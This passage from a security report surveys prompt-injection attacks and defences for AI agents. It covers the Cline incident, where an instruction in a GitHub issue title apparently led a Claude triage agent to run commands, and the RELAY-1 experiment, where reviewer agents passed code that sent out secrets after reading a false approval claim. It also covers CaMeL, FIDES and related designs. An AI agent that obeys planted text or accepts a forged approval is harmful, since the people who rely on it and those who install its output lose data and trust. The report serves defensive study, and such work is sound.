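The training reduced usefulness only slightly. Without an attack, Qwen3.6-27B completed 93.8% of the user's tasks before the training and 92.8% after it, compared with 84.5% after the earlier method. Under the strongest search, its completion rate fell from 97.5% to 90%. Llama's low attack success rate before training does not clearly show resistance, because that model completed only about 40% of ordinary tasks and may have been too weak to carry out many of the attacks.

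The test used only 40 pairs of user task and attacker goal, so 2.5% is one pair and 10% is four. The model that wrote the attacks had only 4 billion parameters, nobody adapted its method to PIPETTE, and no people took part. He and colleagues say a larger budget might achieve higher rates. The practice tasks also shared some tools with AgentDojo, such as email and banking, which may have helped. So PIPETTE has done well against attackers that adapt, but it has not yet been tested against the full range of attackers that Nasr and colleagues used.

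### How much a low rate is worth

The best argument for training is that it makes attacks take much more effort. In 2022, a single sentence could make GPT-3 abandon a translation. The agents that He and colleagues trained followed 0.4% to 2.2% of pre-written attacks on AgentDojo, on average, and resisted most attempts even by an attacker who could try hundreds of times and see each result. A stranger who emails someone else's assistant usually gets no feedback unless the attack works. Each failed attempt may also give the vendor an example to train on, and the vendor can update the assistant for all its customers at once, as Microsoft did in May 2025.

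But an attacker can keep trying different emails. Suppose a planted email succeeds against a trained model once in 200 attempts, and the attempts are independent. An attacker who sends 500 different emails then has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92). A one-in-200 failure rate would be excellent for accidental mistakes, such as misreading an order number, because nobody is searching for the inputs that cause them.

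The attempts aren't really independent, which probably makes things worse for the defender. Everyone who uses an assistant has much the same model, so a text that works in one company is likely to work in others until the vendor notices. An attacker can also test emails on their own mailbox instead of the victim's, because anyone can buy access to a commercial assistant. Reddy and Gujral note that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, so one email that works could be used many times.

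Training also protects only the interfaces it covers. PIPETTE's second check covers tool calls, but EchoLeak's data leaked through the text of an answer, so only the check for planted instructions would have applied. Baser and colleagues found that the resistance gained from training can also disappear if another model reads the untrusted text and passes on its cache.

How much residual risk a builder can accept depends on how much damage one successful attack could do. In the shop, a planted £380 that gets past the model still has to pass the price check and the member of staff, and the most the shop can lose is a refund. For an assistant with access to a whole company's files, one successful attack could expose anything in its context. Training is worthwhile there, but the builder also has to block the routes by which data could leave or use a design such as CaMeL, which keeps untrusted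 text from choosing the agent's actions.

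## Planted requests in software-release pipelines: Cline and RELAY-1

When the last stage of a pipeline publishes software, a planted instruction can affect everyone who installs the next version. In February 2026, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorized version of Cline, an open-source coding assistant. The thief very probably got the credential by putting instructions for an AI agent in the title of a public bug report.

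### How an issue title could reach a release

Cline's developers work on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where anyone with an account can open an issue (a public bug report or feature request). On 21 December 2025 they added an automatic job that started Anthropic's model Claude whenever someone opened an issue. Claude could search the code, run commands and write a first reply. In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan, who found the flaw in this job later that month, describes an attack in four steps:

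1. The job pasted the issue's title into Claude's prompt, so a title could contain instructions. In all of Khan's tests, on a copy of the project, Claude obeyed such a title and installed a program he had chosen.
2. The program ran on a temporary machine with few permissions. But all automatic jobs on the project's main branch shared a cache, a store of files that saves jobs from downloading the same things repeatedly, and the program could replace files in it.
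3. Every night, another job built a test version of Cline using files from the cache, so it would run the attacker's code.
4. The nightly job held the credentials for publishing Cline. The attacker's code could copy them and send them out.

| Stage | Who could influence it | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Triage agent (Claude) | Anyone with a GitHub account | Run commands on a temporary machine, read the code, reply to issues |
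| Shared cache | Any automatic job on the main branch | Nothing itself, but other jobs ran the files in it |
| Nightly release job | Cline's developers and anything that wrote to the cache | Publish test versions |
| Publishing credentials | Whoever held them | Publish any version, including full releases |

Each of these stages could have looked safe when checked on its own. The triage agent couldn't change the code or publish anything, and the only secret it could reach directly was the key to Cline's Anthropic account. The nightly job read no text from outside and published only test versions, while the job for full releases didn't use the cache. But the marketplaces for editor extensions tie a credential to a publisher, not to a single product, and on npm Cline used the same package for test versions and full releases. The nightly job's credentials could therefore publish full releases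 too.

The triage agent did have a visible fault of its own, and the security company Aikido had already published a warning about the same kind of setup. In Cline's *Post-mortem*, Rizwan (2026) admits that letting a model run commands while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". A check of the triage agent alone could have found this, but it would not have shown that the access led to the publishing credentials.

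### From the first report to the unauthorized release

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. He tried to reach Cline three more times and received only a ticket number, so he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the triage job within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials.

By then, somebody else had probably used the flaw. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed the events from archived GitHub activity, with help from an AI tool. Khan's test copy of the project had been public, and on 28 January an unknown account opened an issue in the real project with a title based on his tests. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and renamed it "user error". Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly jobs failed in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of cache tampering.

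On 10 February an anonymous sender told Khan that they held working credentials for Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced them all. But it had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Cline had checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list that one.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used this token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. Its editor extension, which had passed 5 million installs, was unaffected because Cline had replaced those credentials correctly.

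Neither Khan nor Cline gives the number of installations. The Hacker News (2026) reports roughly 4,000, which is a count of downloads by Likhith (2026) of the security company StepSecurity in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*. Another report, collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, put the package's usual traffic at about 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours, so 4,000 is about normal for that length of time. The count probably includes many automated downloads, and fewer than 4,000 people may have ended up with OpenClaw.

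Likhith called OpenClaw dangerous to install secretly because it has broad access to the machine and can run permanently in the background. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News, rated the impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service. Plate's assessment fits this release better, but the thief could have used the same token to publish something much worse.

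No public record traces the token from the planted issue to whoever used it. Khan called the triage job the most obvious starting point but not a certain one, and Rizwan describes the route as one an attacker could take. Still, the copied title, the failed jobs and the anonymous email make this route by far the most likely explanation. Bargury thinks the culprit was a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw, since the same account had tried a similar attack on another company's test project the day before.

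Many other projects have connected an agent to GitHub in this way. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examined 1,033 AI-assisted building blocks for such jobs and found two routes for an attack. A stranger's text can reach the agent's prompt, or the agent's output, shaped by that text, can reach a later script.

### RELAY-1: reviewers that passed harmful code

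No other agent or person looked at the command Claude was about to run. One precaution is to add stages that review a change before anyone can use it. *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act* (Sidot, 2026) tested a pipeline with several such stages in an experiment called RELAY-1. Sidot works for Senthex, which makes a firewall for language models.

The pipeline has five agents, each running a different model from OpenAI, Mistral or Anthropic:

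1. The triage agent reads and labels an issue.
2. The developer agent writes the code.
3. The scanner checks the code for security problems.
4. The reviewer examines it as a senior engineer would.
5. The approver merges and deploys it, which no other agent can do.

The attacker controls only the text of one issue, which asks for a feature that reports usage statistics. The feature would also send the attacker the program's environment variables, settings that often hold passwords and keys. Sidot placed a fake secret among them and counted a run as compromised if the deployed code would have sent it out. Sidot simulated deployment, and no data left the test environment.

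The issue came in two versions. A crude one made the request directly, and a tailored one added that the security team had already approved it and no new review was needed. The experiment produced 280 coded runs, most in groups of 20.

| Request | Scanner | Runs that deployed the harmful code |
|---|---|---|
| Crude | Present | 5% (2 of 40) |
| With a false approval | Present | 10% (4 of 40) |
| With a false approval | Removed | 35% and 55% in two groups of 20 |

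When the request came with a false approval, the scanner passed about 80% of the harmful changes. One reviewer mentioned the environment variables in its note but let the change through, citing the approval, so the reviewing agents had found the harmful line and accepted it. Far fewer than 80% of runs ended in a harmful deployment, partly because the developer agent sometimes kept the feature but removed the secrets, particularly when the scanner had objected.

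The data only partly support Sidot's conclusion that the claim of authority is what breaks the pipeline. The difference between two and four compromised runs out of 40 could easily be chance. In a larger set of runs with the crude request, the scanner blocked 42 of 119 changes (35%), compared with about 20% for the tailored request, so it passed most harmful changes even when nobody claimed approval. Sidot also gives no figure for the crude request without a scanner, so the 55% can't be attributed to the false approval alone. The experiment shows that model reviewers can describe a harmful line and still pass it, and a claim of approval probably makes this more common.

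*Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026) tried to separate two effects that RELAY-1 combines. On 30 invented harmful scenarios, rewording a request as routine work made models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek more likely to comply, while Claude was comparatively resistant. The effect of telling the model that someone had already approved the task varied by model and prompt. Prompting the model to be sceptical sharply reduced compliance. Even RELAY-1's crude request often got past the scanner, perhaps because it already disguised theft as usage statistics.

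Sidot tried two changes to the reviewers' prompts. Telling an agent that it was the only check, instead of one of several, raised the scanner's blocking rate on crude requests from 30% to 41%, which could be chance. Asking it to explain what it had checked raised the rate from 20% to 44% when its prompt described it as the only check, but made no difference when the prompt described it as one of several.

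Senthex's code filter, which observed the runs without intervening, flagged none of the 40 tailored requests. Code often sends data to web addresses, and these requests were harmful because of what data would be sent and who would receive it. A checker that is good at finding accidental errors could also miss this, because the code did what the issue asked.

### Two cases of the confused deputy

In both pipelines, a stranger got a component to use its permissions on their behalf. The term "confused deputy" comes from a similar accident, described in Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. A compiler at the computing company Tymshare could write to its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file,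 but the compiler did, so it replaced the billing records with debugging output.

Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and no way to specify which one it was using. In RELAY-1, the approver has the company's authority to deploy and acts on a request that came from a stranger but reaches it as code and comments from its fellow agents. The same thing happened between the shop's complaints and payments agents, and attackers can also cause it across two protocols.

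The route Khan found at Cline involves two confused deputies. Claude uses its permission to run commands on behalf of the issue's author, and then the nightly job uses its publishing rights on behalf of whoever changed the cache. The nightly job contains no AI model, so making models harder to fool would protect only the first step. Hardy found that his compiler's code was correct when written but became wrong when someone later gave the compiler its licence. Likewise, the nightly job's use of the cache became dangerous when the developers added a job that read strangers' text and could write to the same cache.

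Hardy's remedy is a capability, an object that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. Someone with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to give, so the compiler can't write there for them. The approval reference in RELAY-1's issue is only a name, which anyone can type and which carries no permission.

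### How often planted text passes between agents

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) measured how often attacks succeed on a simulated team of six agents that analyses financial documents. It tested 14 kinds of attack with 50 planted texts each, and counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its role.

| Where the attack entered | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
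| A document an agent retrieved | 48% |
| A response from an outside program (an API response) | 44% |
| A message from another agent | 31% |
| A compromise that misled the coordinating agent | 28% |
| The user's input | 19% |

The 31% is an average over four kinds of message attack, whose success rates ranged from 26% to 36%. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded less often than attacks through outside data, but a filter at the edge of the system does not check those messages. The figures come from one simulated system running GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, all old by 2026. For each kind of attack, Paul and Nandy reported the highest rate among the three models, and they rewrote attack texts that failed at first, so a typical attempt on a typical model would succeed less often.

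Other tests give very different rates. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports success rates of 61% to 72% for prompt injection across three models, and finds that later stages couldn't reliably restore the correct result. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), two attempts to get a secret out of agents connected by the A2A protocol each failed in all five runs. One of them succeeded in three of five runs when it was repeated up to 15 times per run. In a group chat, one agent gave away a secret but the other two didn't repeat it, so the attack didn't become self-replicating.

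With so few runs and such different tasks, these numbers can't be averaged into a general risk.

### Blocking the action when the reviewer fails

Since reviewing agents can fail, a pipeline may need a check that doesn't depend on their judgment. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested one in a four-stage pipeline in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. A supervisor passes a task to a researcher, a validator approves or rejects it, and an executor carries it out on a database of email records. The executor acts only if the approval carries a signed token for that particular task and a separate policy allows the action.

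In the first attack, the researchers replaced the validator with a routine that always forged an approval. Every unsafe task ran without the check, which was certain because the validator no longer reviewed anything. No unsafe task ran with the check in place, which shows that the check works even when the attacker fully controls the validator.

Safin and colleagues then tested the token and the policy separately against an attacker who had the signing key. The token alone stopped nothing, because the attacker could sign the forged approvals. The policy alone stopped every unsafe action. In their words, "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". This raises a question about Paul and Nandy's finding that signing messages and recording their origin cut successful attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. They explain the drop by saying that planted instructions can't forge a signature.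 But an honest agent that repeats a planted instruction will sign the message itself, as every agent in RELAY-1 would have done. Paul and Nandy didn't test the signature and the record of origin separately.

The second attack put a false approval in a document the researcher retrieved, much as RELAY-1 put one in an issue. The validator never approved an unsafe task, but it became so strict that it rejected 49% of the legitimate ones. An extra stage that removed claims of prior approval reduced this to 7%. The false approval was conspicuous. The two experiments had opposite results, which fits the finding that the effect of such claims varies between models and prompts.

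These results come from 60 tasks and one model, gemma4 with 31 billion parameters. The main policy copied the labels marking which tasks were unsafe, so the 0% shows that the executor enforced its rules, not that it could work out what was dangerous. A second policy, written without the labels, gave the same protection, but the same group wrote it and it agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks.

### Recording who asked

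These studies point to a common remedy of recording who asked for an action and checking that before acting, regardless of the message's content. Sidot argues that such a check at the entry to RELAY-1 would have protected it, but didn't test one.

According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), the record of a tool call should link the sources it drew on, its arguments, its output and whatever later used that output. Ordinary software has to keep this record, because a model that has read a false approval may pass it on as real.

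Several systems put the check between the agent and its tools. The gate in *AgentCap* (2026) checks where each argument of a tool call came from. It can refuse a payment whose recipient appears only in untrusted text, while still allowing payments the user asked for. *ToolFence* (2026) labels each argument as coming from the user, a particular tool or the model. A value from a tool counts as authorized only if the user's request pointed to that source. However, another language model makes the final judgment and reads short excerpts of the evidence, so planted text might still influence it.

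A planted request can also seem more trustworthy each time an agent repeats it. SARA, the system in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), prevents this by giving untrusted text no extra authority when it reappears in the agent's history. Under the same rule, the approval in RELAY-1 would still count only as a sentence from an outside issue, however many agents had cited it. The approver would then need a real approval, given through a channel the issue's author can't write to.

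A gate on tool calls could also have stopped Claude from running the command in an issue title, since a stranger may report a bug but has no authority to install software on Cline's machines. Once the stranger's program was running, the gate would have been little use, because the program could write to the cache without another tool call. The record would therefore also have to cover files and which job wrote them.

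The harder problem is that many legitimate requests also come from strangers, as with the shop's complaint emails. An open-source project wants outsiders to report bugs, and a pipeline like RELAY-1's exists to turn those reports into code. Once the developer agent has read an issue and written a hundred lines, no program can reliably tell which lines the issue influenced, so the whole change must be treated as untrusted. The label can then be used only to determine who must approve the change, and often that will be a person. People can approve a few serious actions, such as publishing a release or sending data to a new address, but not every change.

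The check also has to happen before the action. StepSecurity flagged Cline's version 2.3.0 within 14 minutes, partly because it lacked a provenance attestation. This is a signed record that links a package to its source code and the job that built it. Likhith says earlier releases had attestations, while Cline says it introduced them in version 2.4.0. Either way, npm accepted the package because the stolen token was valid.

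Cline now publishes to npm only through its automatic release jobs and keeps no long-lived npm tokens. This blocks the method the thief used, but a hijacked nightly job would still have produced a genuine attestation, because that job would have built the package. So Cline also removed the cache from every job that handles publishing credentials.

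## CaMeL: keeping untrusted data from choosing the actions

Gates such as AgentCap's check a tool call after an agent requests it. Another approach is to decide in advance which model may read untrusted text, and to give that model no tools. This works even if the model follows an instruction planted in the text, whereas a filter has to recognise the instruction and a trained model has to resist it.

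### One model reads and another acts

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed building an assistant from two language models and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model takes requests from the user and can use tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and anything else a stranger could have written, and has no tools. The controller runs the tools, keeps strangers' text in named variables, and shows the privileged model only the names.

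If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the assistant works like this:

1. The privileged model asks for the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user, and the controller fills in the text.

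If the email contains an order to delete the mailbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. That model's summary may repeat the order, so the privileged model must not read the summary either. Willison allows an exception for answers that code can check, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories.

He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It is complicated to build and makes the assistant less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. Two years later, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by a team from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich led by Edoardo Debenedetti, described another weakness. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.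 The privileged model plans the right steps without reading the notes. But the address comes from the quarantined model, which has read them, so someone who plants a false address in the notes receives the document.

The attacker in this example could choose one of the action's arguments but not the action itself. A program's control flow is the choice and order of its actions, and its data flow is the movement of values between them. The dual-model pattern protects the control flow but not the data flow.

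### One request, line by line

CaMeL, the system that the DeepMind paper introduced, is meant to protect both. Its privileged model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. For Bob's document, a program in the style of the example that Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives might look like this:

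```python
notes = find_meeting_notes("latest")
address = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find Bob's email address in [notes]", output_schema=EmailStr)
title = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the document Bob asked for in [notes]", output_schema=str)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Your document",
           body="Here is the document you asked for.",
           attachment=document)
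```

`EmailStr` means that the quarantined model's answer must have the form of an email address.

The interpreter attaches a label to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a later extension of the system, describes the label's two parts: its sources, which record where the value came from, and its readers, the people who may see it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but unlike the capabilities Hardy proposed, which carry permission to use a file, they only provide information to a policy. The policy is a Python function that the interpreter runs before each tool call. It receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason.

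Suppose the user, Bob and a contractor attended the meeting, and all three can read and edit the notes. Bob asked for the spring budget, which only he and the user may read. The policy allows an email to go out without the user's approval only if the recipient may read the attachment. The contractor wants the budget, so he adds a line to the notes that gives an email address he controls as Bob's new one.

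| Value | Normal run | Run with the false line | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `notes` | The meeting notes | The notes with the false line | User, Bob, contractor |
| `address` | bob@client.example | bob@mailbox.example | User, Bob, contractor |
| `title` | Spring budget | Spring budget | User, Bob, contractor |
| `document` | The budget | The budget | User, Bob |
| `send_email` call | Allowed | Stopped until the user approves | |

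The labels are the same in both runs because Bob's real address and the false one both come from the notes. A policy based only on the address's source would have to allow both or block both. CaMeL can still block the false address, bob@mailbox.example, because it isn't on the list of people who may read the budget.

If the contractor had planted an instruction to forward the user's whole mailbox, nothing would have happened, because no line of the program forwards mail. The quarantined model could at most return the instruction as its answer, and an instruction doesn't have the form of an email address.

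For the cracked kettle, such a program could take the order number from the customer's email and the amount from the shop's order record. The £380 in white letters then could not affect the refund amount. A policy could also enforce this, however the program was written. One example rule in CaMeLoT forbids any money transfer in which untrusted data has influenced the recipient or the amount.

### Results and cost

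Willison thought CaMeL was the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI, and the first to claim strong guarantees. Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) said it "seems like an important advance". The guarantees cover what the interpreter will run. How useful the assistant remains has to be measured, and the published measurements disagree.

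CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that it eliminates nearly all of the benchmark's attacks with comparable task performance. Tallam and Miller's short critique, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), reports that CaMeL completes 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. *AgentArmor* (2025), which presents a competing defence, reports 48% for CaMeL in its own tests, compared with 72% for AgentArmor and 73% for an agent without any defence. Neither figure for CaMeL is very reliable, because Tallam and Miller's reference for CaMeL names a different paper and AgentArmor's developers had an interest in the comparison. Some of the difference is probably real, though, because the result depends on how well the planning model writes programs and how strict the policies are.

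*The Devil in the Context* (November 2026) suggests that CaMeL can reduce task completion much more on unfamiliar tasks. The paper first tested several defences against a selection of existing attacks, but none of the attacks succeeded even without a defence, because the model was recent. On newly generated cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, the lowest rate of any system tested. But CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks, while PromptArmor, another defence, completed 90% and allowed 7.5% of the attacks.

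These figures are all multiples of 2.5%, so there were probably about 40 cases, and the difference in security between CaMeL and PromptArmor may come down to two attacks. The difference in usefulness is far too large to be chance. On this evidence, PromptArmor looks like the better choice for an assistant that handles low-value requests. CaMeL's advantage is that it doesn't have to recognise an attack, so rewording one doesn't help the attacker change the plan. Nasr and colleagues found that rewording can be very effective against defences that rely on recognising or resisting attacks.

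CaMeL also takes more computation than an unprotected agent. Tallam and Miller say the two models roughly double the number of calls, and estimate that a request involving ten emails could take more than ten seconds with GPT-4. These figures are only a rough guide, because CaMeL's planner writes the whole program at once, while an ordinary agent has to run its model again after every tool result.

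Some of the extra work can go to a smaller, cheaper model, because extracting an address is easier than writing a program. This quarantined model could even run on the user's own computer, in which case the company hosting the planning model would see the user's request but not their emails.

### FIDES: labels inside an ordinary agent loop

CaMeL's planner writes its program before any model reads untrusted data. FIDES, a system from Microsoft, keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. It adds a form of information-flow control, an older technique that labels data with its origin and permitted readers, tracks those labels, and uses them to decide where the data may go.

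Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give exact rules for combining labels. If the agent produces something from two pieces of data, x and y, then

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(x, y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem may read x, and Ben, Cem and Dia may read y. Only Ben and Cem may read a summary of both. If the same groups could have written x and y respectively, any of the four could have influenced the summary. As data mixes, fewer people may therefore read it and more people might have tampered with it.

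Two policies use these labels. A consequential call, such as a payment, may run only if the decision to make it and all its arguments come from trusted data. A call that sends information out may run only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

An agent that applied these rules naively would soon be stuck, because once it read one outside email, all its later decisions would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides data in a variable if showing it to the model would lower the trust in the conversation. The rest stays visible, so the model might see an email's date and the name of the variable that holds its text.

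Sometimes the agent can't choose its next step without knowing something about the hidden text. For example, the user asks it to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to create the calendar event. FIDES lets a quarantined model answer the question in a narrow format:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and their text goes into a variable.
2. The quarantined model answers yes or no to whether they contain a meeting request.
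3. The agent reads this answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model copies the date, time and participants into fixed fields, which also go into a variable.
5. The agent creates the event from that variable without reading it.

A planted instruction could still produce a false event, but it can't lead the agent to use any other tool. FIDES records the answer's format in its label, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, while a free sentence can contain an entire instruction. A policy can then let an untrusted yes or no influence an action but block an untrusted sentence from doing so. The influence adds up if an agent asks many such questions. The developers left this mechanism out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the benchmark's tasks need it, so its practical value has not been measured.

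The table shows how many AgentDojo tasks GPT-4o completed without an attack. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Steps depend on what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
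| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, none succeeded against either. Hiding text in variables did not stop every attack on its own, because the agent could still open a variable and read the planted instruction. The policies therefore provide the security, and the variables recover some of the usefulness lost to the policies.

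Travel is the exception. Its tools could mostly run even after the agent had read untrusted text, so the variables only gave GPT-4o a chance to mix up their names. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, handled the variables better and raised FIDES from 41% to 68% in travel. FIDES's remaining losses in banking are largely intentional, since many of those tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies exist to prevent.

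In another banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts, which were trusted, but the descriptions were in variables. It changed the password because of a large payment, without opening any description. This broke no rule, and AgentDojo counted the task as done, although the agent had only guessed that the payment was suspicious.

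The count of zero successful attacks also needs qualification. Microsoft's researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo targets it, so no attack in the benchmark could come through a field labeled trusted. In practice, someone has to decide who can write to each field, and may get it wrong. The researchers also reviewed the few successes that AgentDojo recorded and excluded them, partly because some only altered a text without changing what the agent did.

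### Six patterns for narrower agents

Both systems let an agent take on fairly general tasks. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can become reliably safe while they use the current kind of language model, and ask what narrower agents could do safely. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to achieve this:

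- **Action selector.** The model translates a request into one of a few fixed actions, such as sending the customer a link to their last order, and never sees the result.
- **Plan, then execute.** The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. A planted text in the user's calendar can't add a step, but it can change the body of an email that the plan sends.
- **Map-reduce.** A separate model with no tools reads each document and returns something narrow, such as whether it is an invoice. Code or another model then works on these answers, so one malicious document can't affect how the system reads the others.
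- **Dual LLM.** This is Willison's pattern.
- **Code, then execute.** The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models, as in CaMeL.
- **Context minimization.** The system deletes text once it has served its purpose. A car dealer's chatbot can turn a customer's question into a database search, then drop the question before it writes the reply, so a demand for a large discount in the question can't affect the reply.

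The first pattern is the safest and the least flexible. It would suit a shop's menu of standard replies but not the complaint about the cracked kettle, which someone has to read. The fifth can handle that complaint but needs an interpreter, labels and policies. In ten case studies, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues often combine patterns. Their customer-service chatbot combines the action selector with context minimization, and their email assistant can use any of three patterns. They match only the dual-model pattern to a software engineering agent. That pattern would have kept the title of a Cline bug report away from the model that ran commands.

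### Policies and approvals

CaMeL's developers wrote that prompt injection is not fully solved, partly because users have to write security policies and keep them up to date. Each tool needs its own policy, and Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They suggest writing the rules in a dedicated policy language and sharing common ones, such as a ban on sending files outside the company. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he hasn't fully worked out Amazon's permission system and is nervous about any design that asks ordinary users to think about security policies.

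When the rules don't settle a case, the system has to ask the user. In the example with Bob, the policy stops the false address, but it would also stop the real one if nobody had yet given Bob access to the budget. Someone who sees such questions all day stops reading them. Tallam and Miller would therefore allow harmless actions, such as listing calendar events, without asking, ask for a light confirmation for changes within the user's own files, and require strong approval for emails and payments. This seems sensible, although their claim that such tiers preserve over 90% of legitimate work comes from research on ordinary access control.

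Another problem is that CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If the program lacks the approval step, CaMeL may run a long analysis and fail on the last line. Before anything runs, CaMeLoT maps the program's possible paths and uses a model checker to test all of them against the rules. If it finds a path that breaks a rule, it returns that path to the planning model, which can repair the program. It can also enforce rules about a whole run, such as requiring the program to close every ticket it opens. It simplifies loops to check them, so it sometimes rejects safe programs.

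### Tasks whose plan depends on what the agent reads

A user may ask an assistant to do whatever today's to-do list says. The planner can't write a program for this without reading the list, and reading it would again let untrusted data choose the actions. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent, and strict separation does badly on them.

A planner can, however, prepare for several possibilities. The shop's program could ask the quarantined model whether a customer wants a refund, a replacement or advice, and contain a branch for each. The email's content then determines which branch runs, but it can't add a new one.

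Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, extended this approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planner never sees the screen, so it has to anticipate cookie banners, failed clicks and windows that are already open. Its programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each program was fallbacks that never ran. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the approach kept up to 57% of the performance of the strongest models. The researchers counted a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, so a single run would do worse. Unexpected situations are also much more common on a screen than with a list of email tools, and the 57% may reflect the planner's ability as much as the merits of separating it from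 the screen.

An attacker who can't add a branch to the program can still influence which branch runs, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contains a fake cookie banner. The program asks the quarantined model to find the cookie banner and clicks whatever it finds, so the agent goes to the attacker's site. CaMeL's policies do little to prevent this, because a click at a given point on the screen has no fixed meaning, unlike a call that sends an email. The researchers tried two checks, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to confirm the location, but they also designed attacks that exploit the weakness of each.

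### Wrong content and side channels

CaMeL controls where data goes but does much less to ensure that the data is true. The contractor could leave Bob's address alone and change the title in the notes to another document that Bob is allowed to read. The policy would allow the email, and Bob would get the wrong document. Similarly, a planted sentence can make the quarantined model write a false summary, which the interpreter then shows to the user as designed.

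Tallam and Miller describe a related attack in which a PDF contains an instruction to forward the file, the summary repeats it, and the person reading the summary carries it out. They propose scanning the assistant's answers for such text, but this is another filter, with the usual weaknesses of filters. A user can also introduce a planted instruction by copying text from a malicious web page into the request. CaMeL trusts the user's request completely, so the copied text goes straight to the planner.

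Private data can also leak without appearing in any argument, through routes called side channels. Suppose a program fetches a page from an outside website once for every unpaid invoice. The site's owner can count the visits to learn how many unpaid invoices there are, although the requests contain no invoice data. Errors and delays can also leak information if they occur only when a private value meets some condition.

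FIDES has the same limit by design. Its guarantee covers data that the agent passes directly to a tool, but not what an observer can infer from the order or timing of the calls. A guarantee that also covered the order would in effect forbid the agent from sending anything public after reading anything private. Tallam and Miller suggest the narrower remedy of capping the number of repetitions and adding a strict mode that blocks or asks about any action inside a loop whose length depends on a secret. For most assistants, a leaked count is much less serious than a leaked mailbox.

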